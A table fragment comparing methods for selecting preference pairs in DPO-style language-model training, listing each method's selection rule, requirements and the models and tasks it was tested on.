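| ComPO | Pairs with clearly different log-probabilities for DPO, and some close ones for random trials | Log-probabilities and over 1,000 trials per step | Models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on general chat |
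| DCRM | The two responses per prompt with the most reward difference for their distance | Several responses per prompt and a reward model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, on UltraFeedback prompts |
| CHES filtering | Pairs that the model represents least alike | One pass of the data through the model | Refusals on SORRY-Bench, and general chat with Llama-3-8B |
| Active preference learning | Uncertain prompts and pairs with a large difference in implicit reward | New responses and scores throughout training | Online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters |
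| Smaller-model rejects | Wrong answers from a model smaller than the student | A smaller model and a way to check answers | Programming and mathematics, with students of 7 to 72 billion parameters |
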